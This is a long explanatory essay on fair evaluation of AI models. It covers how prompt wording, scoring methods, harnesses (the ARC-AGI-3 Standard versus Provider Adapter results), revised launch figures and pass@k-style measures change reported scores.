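Examples can interfere with reasoning too. Ariel and colleagues placed five GSM8K problems, with answers but no working, before the real question. This lowered accuracy by 5.67 points on average in the requested condition but raised it by 2.87 points in the forced condition. The reason seems to be that the examples taught the models to answer briefly, as the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. An evaluator who adds a few solved items just to show the answer format may therefore suppress the reasoning that the test is meant to measure. DeepSeek's developers also found in 2025 that examples consistently lowered the scores of their reasoning model R1 (see the table of past claims).

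The forced condition isn't a pure measure of ability without written reasoning, because starting a model's reply and cutting it short can change how it answers. For the current flagship models of three leading developers, there is no simple alternative, since users can no longer switch the reasoning off. Anyone who reports a "direct answer" score for such a model has to say how they obtained it. (How much these models reason is also a setting, which the next section takes up.)

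### Politeness, labels and layout

Wording unrelated to the task can greatly change a model's score on individual questions. In the first Wharton report, *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and a smaller version of it 198 graduate-level science questions, 100 times each per prompt. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". For GPT-4o, the two wordings differed by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 in the opposite direction on another. Over the whole test, these differences almost entirely cancelled out. Someone who tried both prompts on only a few chosen questions could therefore find that politeness helps a lot or hurts a lot, depending on the questions.

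Telling the model to play an expert doesn't seem to do much either. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* describes a later Wharton test of six models on graduate-level questions. Accuracy didn't consistently improve, and some results got worse.

The instruction on how to format the answer mattered more. When Meincke and colleagues removed it, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right on all 100 attempts fell by 8.6 percentage points, but the share it got right on most attempts barely changed. The instruction seems to have made the model more consistent without making it much more knowledgeable, although replies without a fixed format are also harder to mark.

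*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examines that last possibility. Earlier researchers had found that trivial changes to a prompt could move scores and even rankings by a lot. Hua and colleagues give an example from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test unrelated to ARC-AGI, in which labelling the options with numbers instead of letters reversed the ranking of four models. They suspected that such changes came largely from the scoring methods. To check, they ran seven models on six tests with 12 prompt wordings each, and marked the results both by conventional rules and with a language model judge.

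With conventional scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt's wording. With the judge, the standard deviation across wordings fell from 28 points to half a point. (The paper gives the range with the judge as 17 points, probably a misprint for 1.7, since a range of 17 is impossible with so small a standard deviation across 12 wordings.) The rankings of the four open models also became much steadier. Their average correlation between wordings rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time.

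Hua and colleagues make a good case that much of the reported sensitivity to wording came from scoring. Their case doesn't depend on trusting the judge, because on the MATH problems, where the conventional scorer could recognize equivalent expressions, rankings were about as steady with that scorer as with the judge. But on the multiple-choice tests, the two methods differed in more than strictness. The conventional scorer compared the probabilities that the model gave to each option, while the judge read an answer that the model had written. Letting the model write its answer may account for some of the steadier rankings on those tests.

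A model's total score can also stay steady while its results on individual questions change. Human raters checked the answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 wordings. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either right under every wording or wrong under every wording. The wording changed the result on the other 27%, and on 48% of the graduate-level science questions. Hua and colleagues present this as evidence of stability, which is reasonable for a total over hundreds of questions. It is less reassuring for anyone who wants to know whether a model can solve a particular problem.

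Ariel and colleagues' results help rank these effects by size. They used 24 randomly drawn prompt templates that varied in wording and layout. Switching from one template to another usually didn't change which of two models gained more from step-by-step prompting; the result was the same in 92% to 96% of pairs. Rewording the one sentence that asked for the final answer reversed the order in 13% of pairs on GSM8K, because it changed how often the models wrote out their steps. When the researchers forced the answers instead, the same rewordings reversed only 1%. An evaluator with limited time should therefore check first whether the prompt lets the model write out its steps, then whether the scorer can read the replies, and only after that details such as commas and polite phrasing.

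### Rules for a fair prompt

These findings suggest some rules:

1. **State the task and the form of the answer.** The model should not lose marks for failing to guess that the scorer wants a whole number after the words "Final answer".
2. **Let the model write out its working, and let it reply that a question has no answer.** Without the second permission, a model that gives an earnest answer to nonsense may only be doing what it was told. Apple's unsolvable River Crossing puzzles had the same fault.
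3. **Give away no part of the solution.** "Break the problem into steps" is fine for the baker problem, but "first work out how many rolls there were" is not.
4. **Settle the wording on separate items.** The items that count towards the score should play no part in choosing the prompt.
5. **Try several wordings on the real test and report the spread.** If the spread is large, the evaluator should check the scorer before blaming the model.

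If the prompt allows a model to answer "I don't know", the model may do so too often. Davis's version of GPT-3 replied "I don't know" when asked whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's license. A test that allows this reply should include both answerable and unanswerable questions, and mark the model down for declining the answerable ones.

An evaluator can follow the third rule when comparing prompts by changing only the wording being tested. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) used a direct prompt and a step-by-step prompt that differed only in their instructions about reasoning, and neither gave hints about the answers. Worked examples need more care because they can reveal a method, as the florist example would, or an accidental pattern, as the "How" questions did.

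The fourth rule matters because the highest score among many prompts is partly due to luck. Suppose 12 wordings are equally good, but chance makes their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the 12 scores will then be about 3 points too high on average. On the invented test, that would raise a model's score from 87 to the pass mark.

### One prompt for every model, or the best prompt for each

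An evaluator comparing several models can give them all the same prompt or look for the prompt that suits each model best. Using the same prompt takes little work and leaves little room for favouritism, but it can still favour one model by accident. Hua and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Voronov and colleagues found that no single format is best for all models.

Giving each model its own prompt comes closer to measuring ability. A badly chosen prompt is the kind of obstacle Firestone recommends removing before concluding that an ability is missing. But someone has to search for the better prompts, and developers have an incentive to search harder for their own models. If one model gets the best of 50 wordings and its rival gets the first one tried, the difference in their scores partly reflects the effort spent searching. The comparison is fairer if every model gets the same number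 of trial wordings, tested on the same set of items kept separate from the final test.

The best prompt for testing a claim about what users will get is the one those users will write. Ariel and colleagues estimated the loss from testing under the wrong conditions. They imagined a team that can use step-by-step prompting on only a third of its models and wants to choose the ones that gain most from it. The team asks the other models for just the final answer. If it chose the models by their forced answers, it lost 13 points per chosen model on MATH-500 compared with choosing by requested answers. A team that didn't yet know whether it would force or request answers did best to split its trial between the two.

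For ranking models, averaging each model's scores over the same set of several wordings seems the best compromise. For claiming that a model has or lacks an ability, it is worth the effort to search for a prompt that works well for that model, because a failure with one shared prompt could just be a poor match between the prompt and the model.

### 79 or 91

The prompt in the invented test told the model it could write out its steps, and the model got 91 problems right. The evaluator then replaced that note with "Give only the final number" and ran the same problems again. This time the model got 79 right, a clear fail.

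Even the score of 79 includes some help from written working. In 30 of the 100 replies, the model wrote out its steps anyway, and 27 of those answers were right. Of the 70 replies that were bare numbers, 52 were right. Ariel and colleagues' formula can be used to estimate the model's score with no written working at all. The gain over the requested answers is 91 − 79 = 12 points, and *w* is 0.3, so the gain over forced answers should be about 12 / 0.7, or 17 points. That puts the forced score at about 91 − 17 = 74, which is also the percentage of bare numbers that were right.

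The model's score of 91 with written working is the fair one to compare with the pass mark of 90, because the adults had pen and paper. If the evaluator had made them do 14 × 12 − 95 in their heads, their average would surely have been lower too. The model's score of 79 without written working would be the right figure for a different claim, such as one about an app that asks the model only for a number. The announcement should therefore mention that the model could write out its working.

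Before the test, the evaluator used 20 other problems to choose the original wording, and also wrote four alternatives. All five prompts let the model write out its working and differ only in phrasing and layout. The alternatives give scores of 89, 90, 91 and 92. Some of that variation would probably appear even if the evaluator ran the same prompt five times. The official result is still 91, because the evaluator chose the original prompt in advance, but the report also gives the range of 89 to 92. An evaluator who chose the wording after seeing all five scores could have announced either a pass or a fail.

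## Tools, memory and computing budget: the ARC-AGI-3 scores

In the invented example, rewording the prompt moved the score by 12 points. Changing the harness, the software around the model, can move a score much further. In September 2026, ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same private set of 55 ARC-AGI-3 games with two different harnesses. It scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other. By then, people had been arguing for months about which kind of harness gives the fair score.

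### The rule against special harnesses

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, its makers ruled that official scores would use no harness. In practice, this meant using as little software around the model as possible, since no model can play without some. The models got no tools, and each got the same short prompt, which said that it was playing a game, that it should try to win, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.50%.

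The foundation wanted to know how well a model copes with problems that nobody has prepared it for. *ARC-AGI-3* describes two kinds of preparation that would spoil the measurement, because the score would partly reflect the intelligence of the people who built the system. In *task-specific overfitting*, someone who knows the public games builds a system and tests it on those same games. To show how much this can inflate a score, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. In *domain-specific overfitting*, someone builds a system for this type of game, perhaps by training it on many imitations or by writing strategies into the harness.

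The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On the game BP35, it scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that models could read the grids and send moves well enough, and that success with an engineered harness doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games.

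The 97.1% is good evidence that the models could read the grids. The other conclusion is less well supported because, by the paper's own account, the harness carried over to at least one unfamiliar game, TR87, which was not among the three the researchers worked from. The results don't show that every improvement to a harness is specific to the games its builders had in mind, but they do show that a harness can help enormously on one game and not at all on another, which is a good reason to distrust a score from a handful of games.

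The paper predicted that some improvements would be general, and that the developers would build the best ideas from harnesses into their own products, as they had done with step-by-step reasoning.

### What the model forgot between moves

Scores stayed low through the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays by two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Around the start of June, ARC Prize reworded the standard prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which put the new record at 1.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8% in July. Later that month, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

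OpenAI found Sol's low score puzzling because the same model had finished a Pokémon game and solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. Its researchers read some of Sol's attempts and traced much of the model's difficulty to two features of the harness.

One was that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. A reasoning model writes this reasoning, which the user doesn't see, before it replies. Suppose it presses a key, a blue block slides to the wall, and it writes in its private reasoning that blocks slide until something stops them. If its reply contains only the next move, that conclusion is gone a turn later. The model can still see that the block moved, but it has to work out why again. With *retained reasoning* switched on, the private reasoning stays in the conversation for the model to build on.

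The harness also limited how much of the game's history the model could see. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages, a method called *rolling truncation*. Each grid has 64 × 64 cells, so at one character per cell the limit leaves room for about 42 grids. On a level that takes 50 moves, the model would no longer see the first grids by the time it finished. OpenAI replaced truncation with *compaction*, which summarizes a long history and continues from the summary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the later model, acknowledges that compaction can lose details too, such as why an attempted fix failed.

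With both settings on, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text. Neither setting included instructions for playing the games. The drop in text supports OpenAI's explanation, because a model that remembers the rules doesn't have to keep working them out. The experiment follows Firestone's advice to remove a possible obstacle and test again.

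The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2% and another Sol score of 7.8%. The 38.3% comes from the public games and the other two scores from private ones, so the results can't show which company's model was ahead. The right baseline for Sol's 38.3% is 13.3%.

ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. The Decoder reports that he still ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings that were available to every customer and not made for ARC-AGI-3. Chollet conceded that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less even, but he considered this acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

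### 62.7% or 99.9%

ARC Prize put this into practice with Astra. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward whatever notes it writes in its replies. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much working-out a model does before it replies:

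| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Effort made a large difference only with the Standard harness, perhaps because a model that has to rebuild its understanding at every move gains more from reasoning hard each time.

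Runs with more thinking also usually cost less, and the run at maximum effort cost the least with either harness. A model that thinks longer before each move probably makes fewer moves, and so fewer requests to pay for. Across the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used about half as many tokens and finished 3.66 times faster. Even so, the 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, compared with roughly $13 to $18 for a human tester.

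A spending limit can also determine whether a model passes. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* limits each run to $10,000, but all twelve of these runs went over that. If ARC Prize had stopped them at the limit, Astra would have left games unfinished and scored lower.

Oddly, the table shows that with the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize ran each setting once, so luck may explain some of the 17.7-point gap, but probably not all of it. If luck in one game doesn't affect another, the difference between two such runs on 55 games should have a standard deviation from chance alone of at most about 8 points.

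ARC Prize offered no explanation. A model with its private reasoning switched off may reason in its reply, as many models did in Ariel and colleagues' experiments. The Standard harness keeps replies, so the model could still use that reasoning on the next turn. At low effort, the model would reason privately and no longer have that reasoning on the next turn. The run with no reasoning was the most expensive of the twelve, which fits this explanation because writing long replies and rereading them every turn would raise the cost. With the adapter, which keeps private reasoning, low effort did slightly better than no reasoning. Comparing the length of Astra's replies in the no-reasoning and low-effort Standard runs would be a simple way to check this explanation.

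So Astra passed with one harness and failed with the other. With the adapter, it met the makers' standard of matching human efficiency on unfamiliar games, at least on the private games that ARC Prize uses for commercial models. With the Standard harness it fell well short, and ARC Prize says that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions too. The foundation said that it was not claiming Astra was such a system, and announced that it would report both results from then on. (Whether accepting the adapter moved the goalposts is a question for a later section.)

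### The comparison in the launch table

OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used the company's own harness, with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance". Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the table compared an old model without the memory features to a new model with them.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and admits that the outlet's own launch coverage had repeated the comparison without the caveat. The published scores allow fairer ones:

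| Model | Standard harness | With retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (13.3% on public games) | 38.3% on public games |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

With the Standard harness, Astra leads Sol by 55 points. With the two memory features, it leads by about 62, though that figure mixes public and private games. The launch table showed a lead of 92 points, part of which came from the harness. But TNW's title overstates the harness's role. Sol reached only 38.3% with the same two features, so the harness can't have produced Astra's 99.9% without a much better model.

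### The figures that OpenAI revised

Other numbers on the launch page changed after OpenAI first published it on 3 September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies. The last column below combines Forlini's findings with the figures that later stood on OpenAI's page:

| Test and model | First version | Later that day | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
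| OpenAI's hallucination test, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Same test, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83%, then 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench on recent software flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch also gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's table suggests why that number changed. Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, and OpenAI's page says that it reports the highest score at any effort level. Taking the best of six runs slightly inflates a model's score, as does taking the best of several prompts.

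OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. It gave a specific explanation for one change, saying that Sol's 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI wasn't surprised by late changes, because developers are often still settling the model's version, budget and harness in the last days before a launch.

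Not all the changes favoured Astra. Both models' hallucination rates fell and rose together, which looks more like a change in how OpenAI ran or graded the test than an attempt to favour Astra. Two of Anthropic's models gained between one and two points on a health test. Nearly all the FrontierMath scores fit a set of 41 problems, and if that was the number used, Fable 5.1's fall from 87.8% to 78% amounts to four problems. Still, for a few hours Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 on that test looked twice as large as it had that afternoon, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell why. Reuel and Hardy noted that Astra's technical document didn't give the number of items in the hallucination test. Chen proposes that companies state what changed in the test whenever they revise a score, which would take them very little effort.

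### The scores at the end of 2026

By December, the best models had almost perfect scores with their developers' memory features, but their scores still differed clearly on the Standard harness. Faisal gives both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, but only the Standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming a harness. That figure presumably comes from the adapter, because it is so far above the model's Standard score.

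| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Changing the harness reverses the order of the top two models. With a pass mark of 75%, only Fable 5.2 would pass using the Standard harness, but all three models would pass using the adapter.

The results page also repeats the launch table's mistake. It lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model in a single column, with GPT-6.2's 100% above GPT-5.6's 7.78% and no label to show that the harnesses differ. ARC Prize promises in its testing policy to label the harness for each result.

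### A shared interface or the conditions of use

If every company brings its own adapter, a gap between two scores could come from the models or from the adapters. ARC Prize's first argument for the Standard harness is that a shared interface rules out the adapters as an explanation. The interface also makes a model's memory visible. In the replays, for example, anyone can read the shorthand notes in which Astra recorded where objects were and which control moved what, but nobody outside OpenAI can read the reasoning that the adapter preserves. Deciding what to write down is also arguably part of the ability that the games test, because an agent in an unfamiliar place has to work out what is worth remembering.

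OpenAI argues that the Standard harness tests its models in a configuration that nobody uses. It trains them to keep their private reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming product. A customer who wants to know what Astra can do on a long task learns little from a test that deletes its reasoning after each move. The shared interface may also favor one model over another, even when the software is identical, just as a single prompt can. According to The Decoder, part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of connection that lacked features Anthropic's already had.

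The human baseline also supports OpenAI's side. ARC Prize's stated policy is to try to use the same procedure for people and models. Its human testers had no scratch pad or code tools, but they could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. A person who had to play from a record of past grids and a few notes would surely need more moves too. The adapter is therefore the fairer condition for testing the claim that a model learns new games as efficiently as people do. The Standard score is better evidence of how well a model manages with only the notes it chooses to write. Someone choosing between products would want each model's score with its own adapter, along with the cost.

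### General settings and task-specific help

An evaluator can accept adapters without accepting every harness. Sol scored much higher on the public games with a purpose-built system than with general settings. It scored 13.3% with the Standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings, but 95.35% with Schema, a harness that *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) introduced in July 2026.

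Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. Schema doesn't change the model, but Zeng and colleagues designed the procedure for these games. When Sol scored below 80 on a game, they reran it at higher effort and kept the better result. The 95.35% is an impressive result for Schema and Sol together, but by Chollet's rule it isn't a score for Sol alone.

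Memory and code tools don't automatically produce such gains. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists mostly unverified results, has a May entry for OpenClaw, a harness that has memory and code tools and that ARC Prize adapted to the games. It scored 5.2% on the public set. ARC Prize had deliberately built as much human intelligence as it could into another harness, which scored 95.3% a month earlier.

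Where the useful knowledge came from matters more than whether the model had a tool. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the patrols. If the harness had included a maze solver, the solver's author would deserve some of the credit, but Astra wrote its own, and the harness only provided a place to run it. The result is still a score for a model with a code tool, and ARC Prize warns against comparing it directly with the scores of people who had none.

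An evaluator can ask whether the developer already offers the feature for other work, whether it contains anything about the test, and whether it helps on items that its designers never saw. Retained reasoning and compaction do well on all three criteria. OpenAI already used them in its products, they contain no strategies, and with Astra they raised the score on private games. However, OpenAI looked for better settings after a poor score, and a company whose model had done well would have had less reason to look.

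### What an olympiad medal shows

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, had made the general argument a year earlier. In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, the minimum for a gold medal. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reproduces Tao's response in full.

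Contestants at the olympiad get four and a half hours for three problems, with pen and paper and no help. Tao asks what would happen if a team leader gave them several days per problem, rewrote the questions in a more convenient form, or let them use computers and textbooks. The leader might also let all six students work together, steer them away from dead ends, or submit only the best of their six solutions. If none was good enough, the leader could withdraw the team without disclosing the attempt. The students would still have written every solution, but a team that might not always reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably win gold with some of these changes.

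Most of these changes have equivalents in AI testing. Google's system explored several solutions in parallel, and Google gave it general hints and good solutions to earlier problems. OpenAI's model worked without tools in two sessions of four and a half hours, but a computer can do far more work in that time than a student can. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* reports that the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organization could not validate the methods, the amount of computing or whether any humans had been involved. Tao declined to comment on self-reported results whose methods had not been made public before the contest.

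Mowshowitz accepts the objections but thinks they matter mainly for comparing one model with another. He argues that almost all ordinary high school students would still score zero if given nearly all the advantages Tao lists, so a system that solves five of the six problems has a remarkable ability. The ARC-AGI-3 scores support both Mowshowitz and Tao. Opus 4.6 scored zero on BP35 even with a harness that had worked almost perfectly on another game, so better conditions don't give a model an ability it lacks entirely. But when a model has some of the ability, the conditions can determine whether it scores 62.7% or 99.9%, so a label like "gold" or "human-level" means little unless the conditions are reported with it.

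### 91 without a tool, 96 with one

The evaluator in the invented example now lets the model write short programs, and the harness runs each one and returns the output. The model gets 96 problems right, up from 91. It corrects six arithmetic errors among its nine earlier mistakes. One answer that had been right is now wrong, because the program calculates that a school trip needs 7.2 buses and rounds down to 7.

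The score of 96 is for the model with a code tool, so it is useful to anyone who plans to use the model that way. It can't replace the 91 in the planned announcement, because the adults had no such help. To compare the 96 with people, the evaluator would have to test adults who had calculators. If those adults averaged 97, the model would fail with its tool even though it passes without it.

The code tool at least contains no information about the test. If the evaluator had built in a rule that numbers of buses always round up, the model might have scored 97, but the extra point would have come from the evaluator's work rather than the model's. The evaluator decides to publish both scores and to state the tools, reasoning effort and cost of each run. In the announcement, the evaluator will use the score of 91 and say that the model worked without a calculator or code.

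## How much a single answer counts

The score of 91 in the invented example comes from one attempt at each of 100 problems. A second attempt, or another 100 problems, could give a different score by chance. This is easiest to see with a single answer.

### The weight of one answer

An answer is evidence of an ability if a model with the ability is more likely to give it than a model without. The *likelihood ratio*, which is the first probability divided by the second, measures how strong the evidence is. Suppose a model with the ability gets 90% of items right, while a model without it can only guess. A guess on a four-choice item is right 25% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for a right answer is 0.9/0.25, or 3.6. If the answer is open, as in the baker problem, a guess might be right one time in a thousand, which makes the ratio 0.9/0.001, or 900. Someone who initially thought there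 was a 50% chance that the model had the ability would raise that to 78% after a right four-choice answer, or to 99.9% after a right open one.

A wrong four-choice answer counts against ability by 0.75/0.1, or 7.5. But this assumes that an able model would have shown its ability, and a badly chosen prompt can hide it. Suppose there is an even chance that the prompt reduces an able model to guessing. The able model is then wrong 42.5% of the time (halfway between 10% and 75%), and a wrong answer counts against ability by only 0.75/0.425, or about 1.8. The same calculation for open answers completes the table:

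| Item and prompt | A right answer favours ability by | A wrong answer counts against it by |
|---|---|---|
| Four choices, reliable prompt | 3.6 | 7.5 |
| Four choices, doubtful prompt | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Open answer, reliable prompt | 900 | 10 |
| Open answer, doubtful prompt | 450 | 1.8 |

The last row shows why the maxim that sampling can show the presence of knowledge but not its absence is partly right. With an open answer and a doubtful prompt, one success is much stronger evidence than one failure. More failures with the same prompt add little. Even a hundred in a row count against ability by a factor of no more than about 2, because there was an even chance that the prompt would spoil all of them. An evaluator who wants stronger evidence of inability has to change the prompt.

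The figure of 900 is also limited because it compares ability only with guessing. A model that had memorized the answer would get the item right at least as often as an able one, so a right answer would not help tell them apart.

### Three right answers in ten

In 2020, users of an online forum argued about how to interpret GPT-3's mixed results. One of them had given GPT-3 some common-sense questions that Gary Marcus had used to criticize GPT-2, and thought it handled them well. GPT-3 still made mistakes. When told that there were three plates with one cookie on each, it counted eight cookies. It then wrote the questioner's next line, which corrected the answer to three.

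Another user argued that "What is six plus eight?" has infinitely many wrong answers, so a model that answers it correctly in 3 of 10 tries must have some understanding. The user admitted that the argument is weaker if the model tends to answer with small numbers.

If GPT-3 got three out of ten sums right, it was probably neither guessing blindly nor adding reliably. A model that picked at random from the numbers 1 to 20 would get three or more right only about 1% of the time. A model that adds correctly 90% of the time would get three or fewer right less than once in 100,000 sets of ten.

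One participant had noticed that GPT-3 often missed sums by one. A model that knew only that the answer was 13, 14 or 15, and picked among them at random, would get exactly three right out of ten 26% of the time. A model that added correctly on 30% of its tries and gave unrelated numbers on the rest would do so 27% of the time. Since these chances are nearly equal, we have to look at the wrong answers to tell the two models apart. Several 13s and 15s, rather than unrelated numbers, would suggest that the model had a rough idea of the answer's size. Ten different sums would also be better evidence than ten tries at one sum, which the model might have memorized.

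So three right answers in ten would show that GPT-3 had some information about the answer, but not that it could reason. A right answer is even weaker evidence when the user kept trying until one appeared. A third user asked GPT-3 how many cookies there are on four plates with two cookies each, and needed 20 tries to get 8. Someone guessing numbers from 1 to 20 at random would have a 64% chance of saying 8 at least once in 20 tries.

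The participants never agreed on what it would mean for GPT-3 to "know" something. One asked what to say about a model that explains gravity with Einstein's theory 10% of the time, with Newton's 20% of the time, and with something irrelevant the rest of the time. An evaluator can avoid that question by stating how often the model must succeed to pass.

### Once, every time or by vote

Researchers turn repeated attempts into a score in four main ways:

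- *pass@1* is the chance that a single attempt is right, averaged over the items.
- *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at an item is right.
- *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* attempts at an item are right.
- *Majority voting* takes the most common of *k* answers and marks only that one.

Two models with the same pass@1 can differ enormously on the other measures. Imagine that one model always solves half of the items and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance on every item:

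| Measure | Always right on half the items | Right half the time on every item |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@4 | 50% | 94% |
| pass^4 | 50% | 6% |

To estimate these measures, an evaluator makes *n* attempts at each item, where *n* is at least *k*, and counts the number *c* that are right. Let C(*n*, *k*) be the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. Then, for each item,

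pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

Pass@k is one minus the share of possible choices of k attempts in which every attempt is wrong. Pass^k is the share in which every attempt is right. The evaluator averages each measure over all items. For example, if nine of ten attempts are right, any four of them must include a right one, so pass@4 is 1. Of the 210 ways to choose four attempts, 126 leave out the single failure, so pass^4 is 126/210, or 0.6.

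Raising the observed success rate to the power *k* instead, which would give 0.9⁴, or 0.66, is a biased way to estimate pass^k. For example, a model that is right half the time has a true pass^2 of 25%. In two attempts, it gets both right a quarter of the time, one right half the time and none right a quarter of the time. Squaring the observed rate gives 1, 0.25 and 0 in these cases, for a weighted average of 0.375. The formula gives 1, 0 and 0, for a weighted average of 0.25, which matches the true value. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) proves that the equivalent shortcut for pass@k is also biased.

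Even the unbiased formula needs many attempts when *k* is large. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) made 128 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, the American maths competition, and split each set of 128 into 16 groups of eight. The standard deviation between groups was 2.0 points for pass@1 and 5.5 points for pass@8. With eight attempts, one lucky answer can raise a problem's pass@8 from 0 to 1, but it raises the problem's pass@1 by only 1/8. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts at each problem to estimate pass@k for *k* up to 100.

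### Matching the measure to the claim

Each measure supports a different claim:

| Claim | Measure |
|---|---|
| The model usually answers correctly the first time | pass@1 |
| The model can find a solution if something can check its attempts | pass@k |
| A user can rely on the model *k* times in a row | pass^k |
| The model answers correctly when software takes a vote | Majority voting |

Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 programming problems. A program counted as right if it passed a set of automatic tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. A version with further training solved 37.7% with one attempt and 77.5% with 100. Chen and colleagues describe this measure, pass@k, as the score when an oracle that knows the tests picks the best of k attempts. When they instead picked the program to which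 the model had assigned the highest average probability per token, the further-trained version solved 44.5%. The 77.5% score therefore applies to a programmer who already has the tests, while a user without them would get something closer to 44.5%.

Like the programmer, a mathematician who can run every attempt through a proof checker needs only one success. But pass@k is nearly useless on multiple-choice items, because ten random guesses at a four-choice item will include at least one correct answer 94% of the time.

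Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* because a business can't give each customer the best of several attempts. They had models handle requests from simulated shop and airline customers, such as returning a water bottle, and checked whether the company's database ended up in the right state. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task on all eight attempts, was about 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61⁸), so GPT-4o must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others.

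*SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^k by pass@1 to separate consistency from ability. For GPT-4o on the shop tasks with *k* = 8, the ratio would be about 0.4. A model that always repeats its successes has a ratio of 1 even if it solves few tasks, so the ratio is useful only alongside pass@1.

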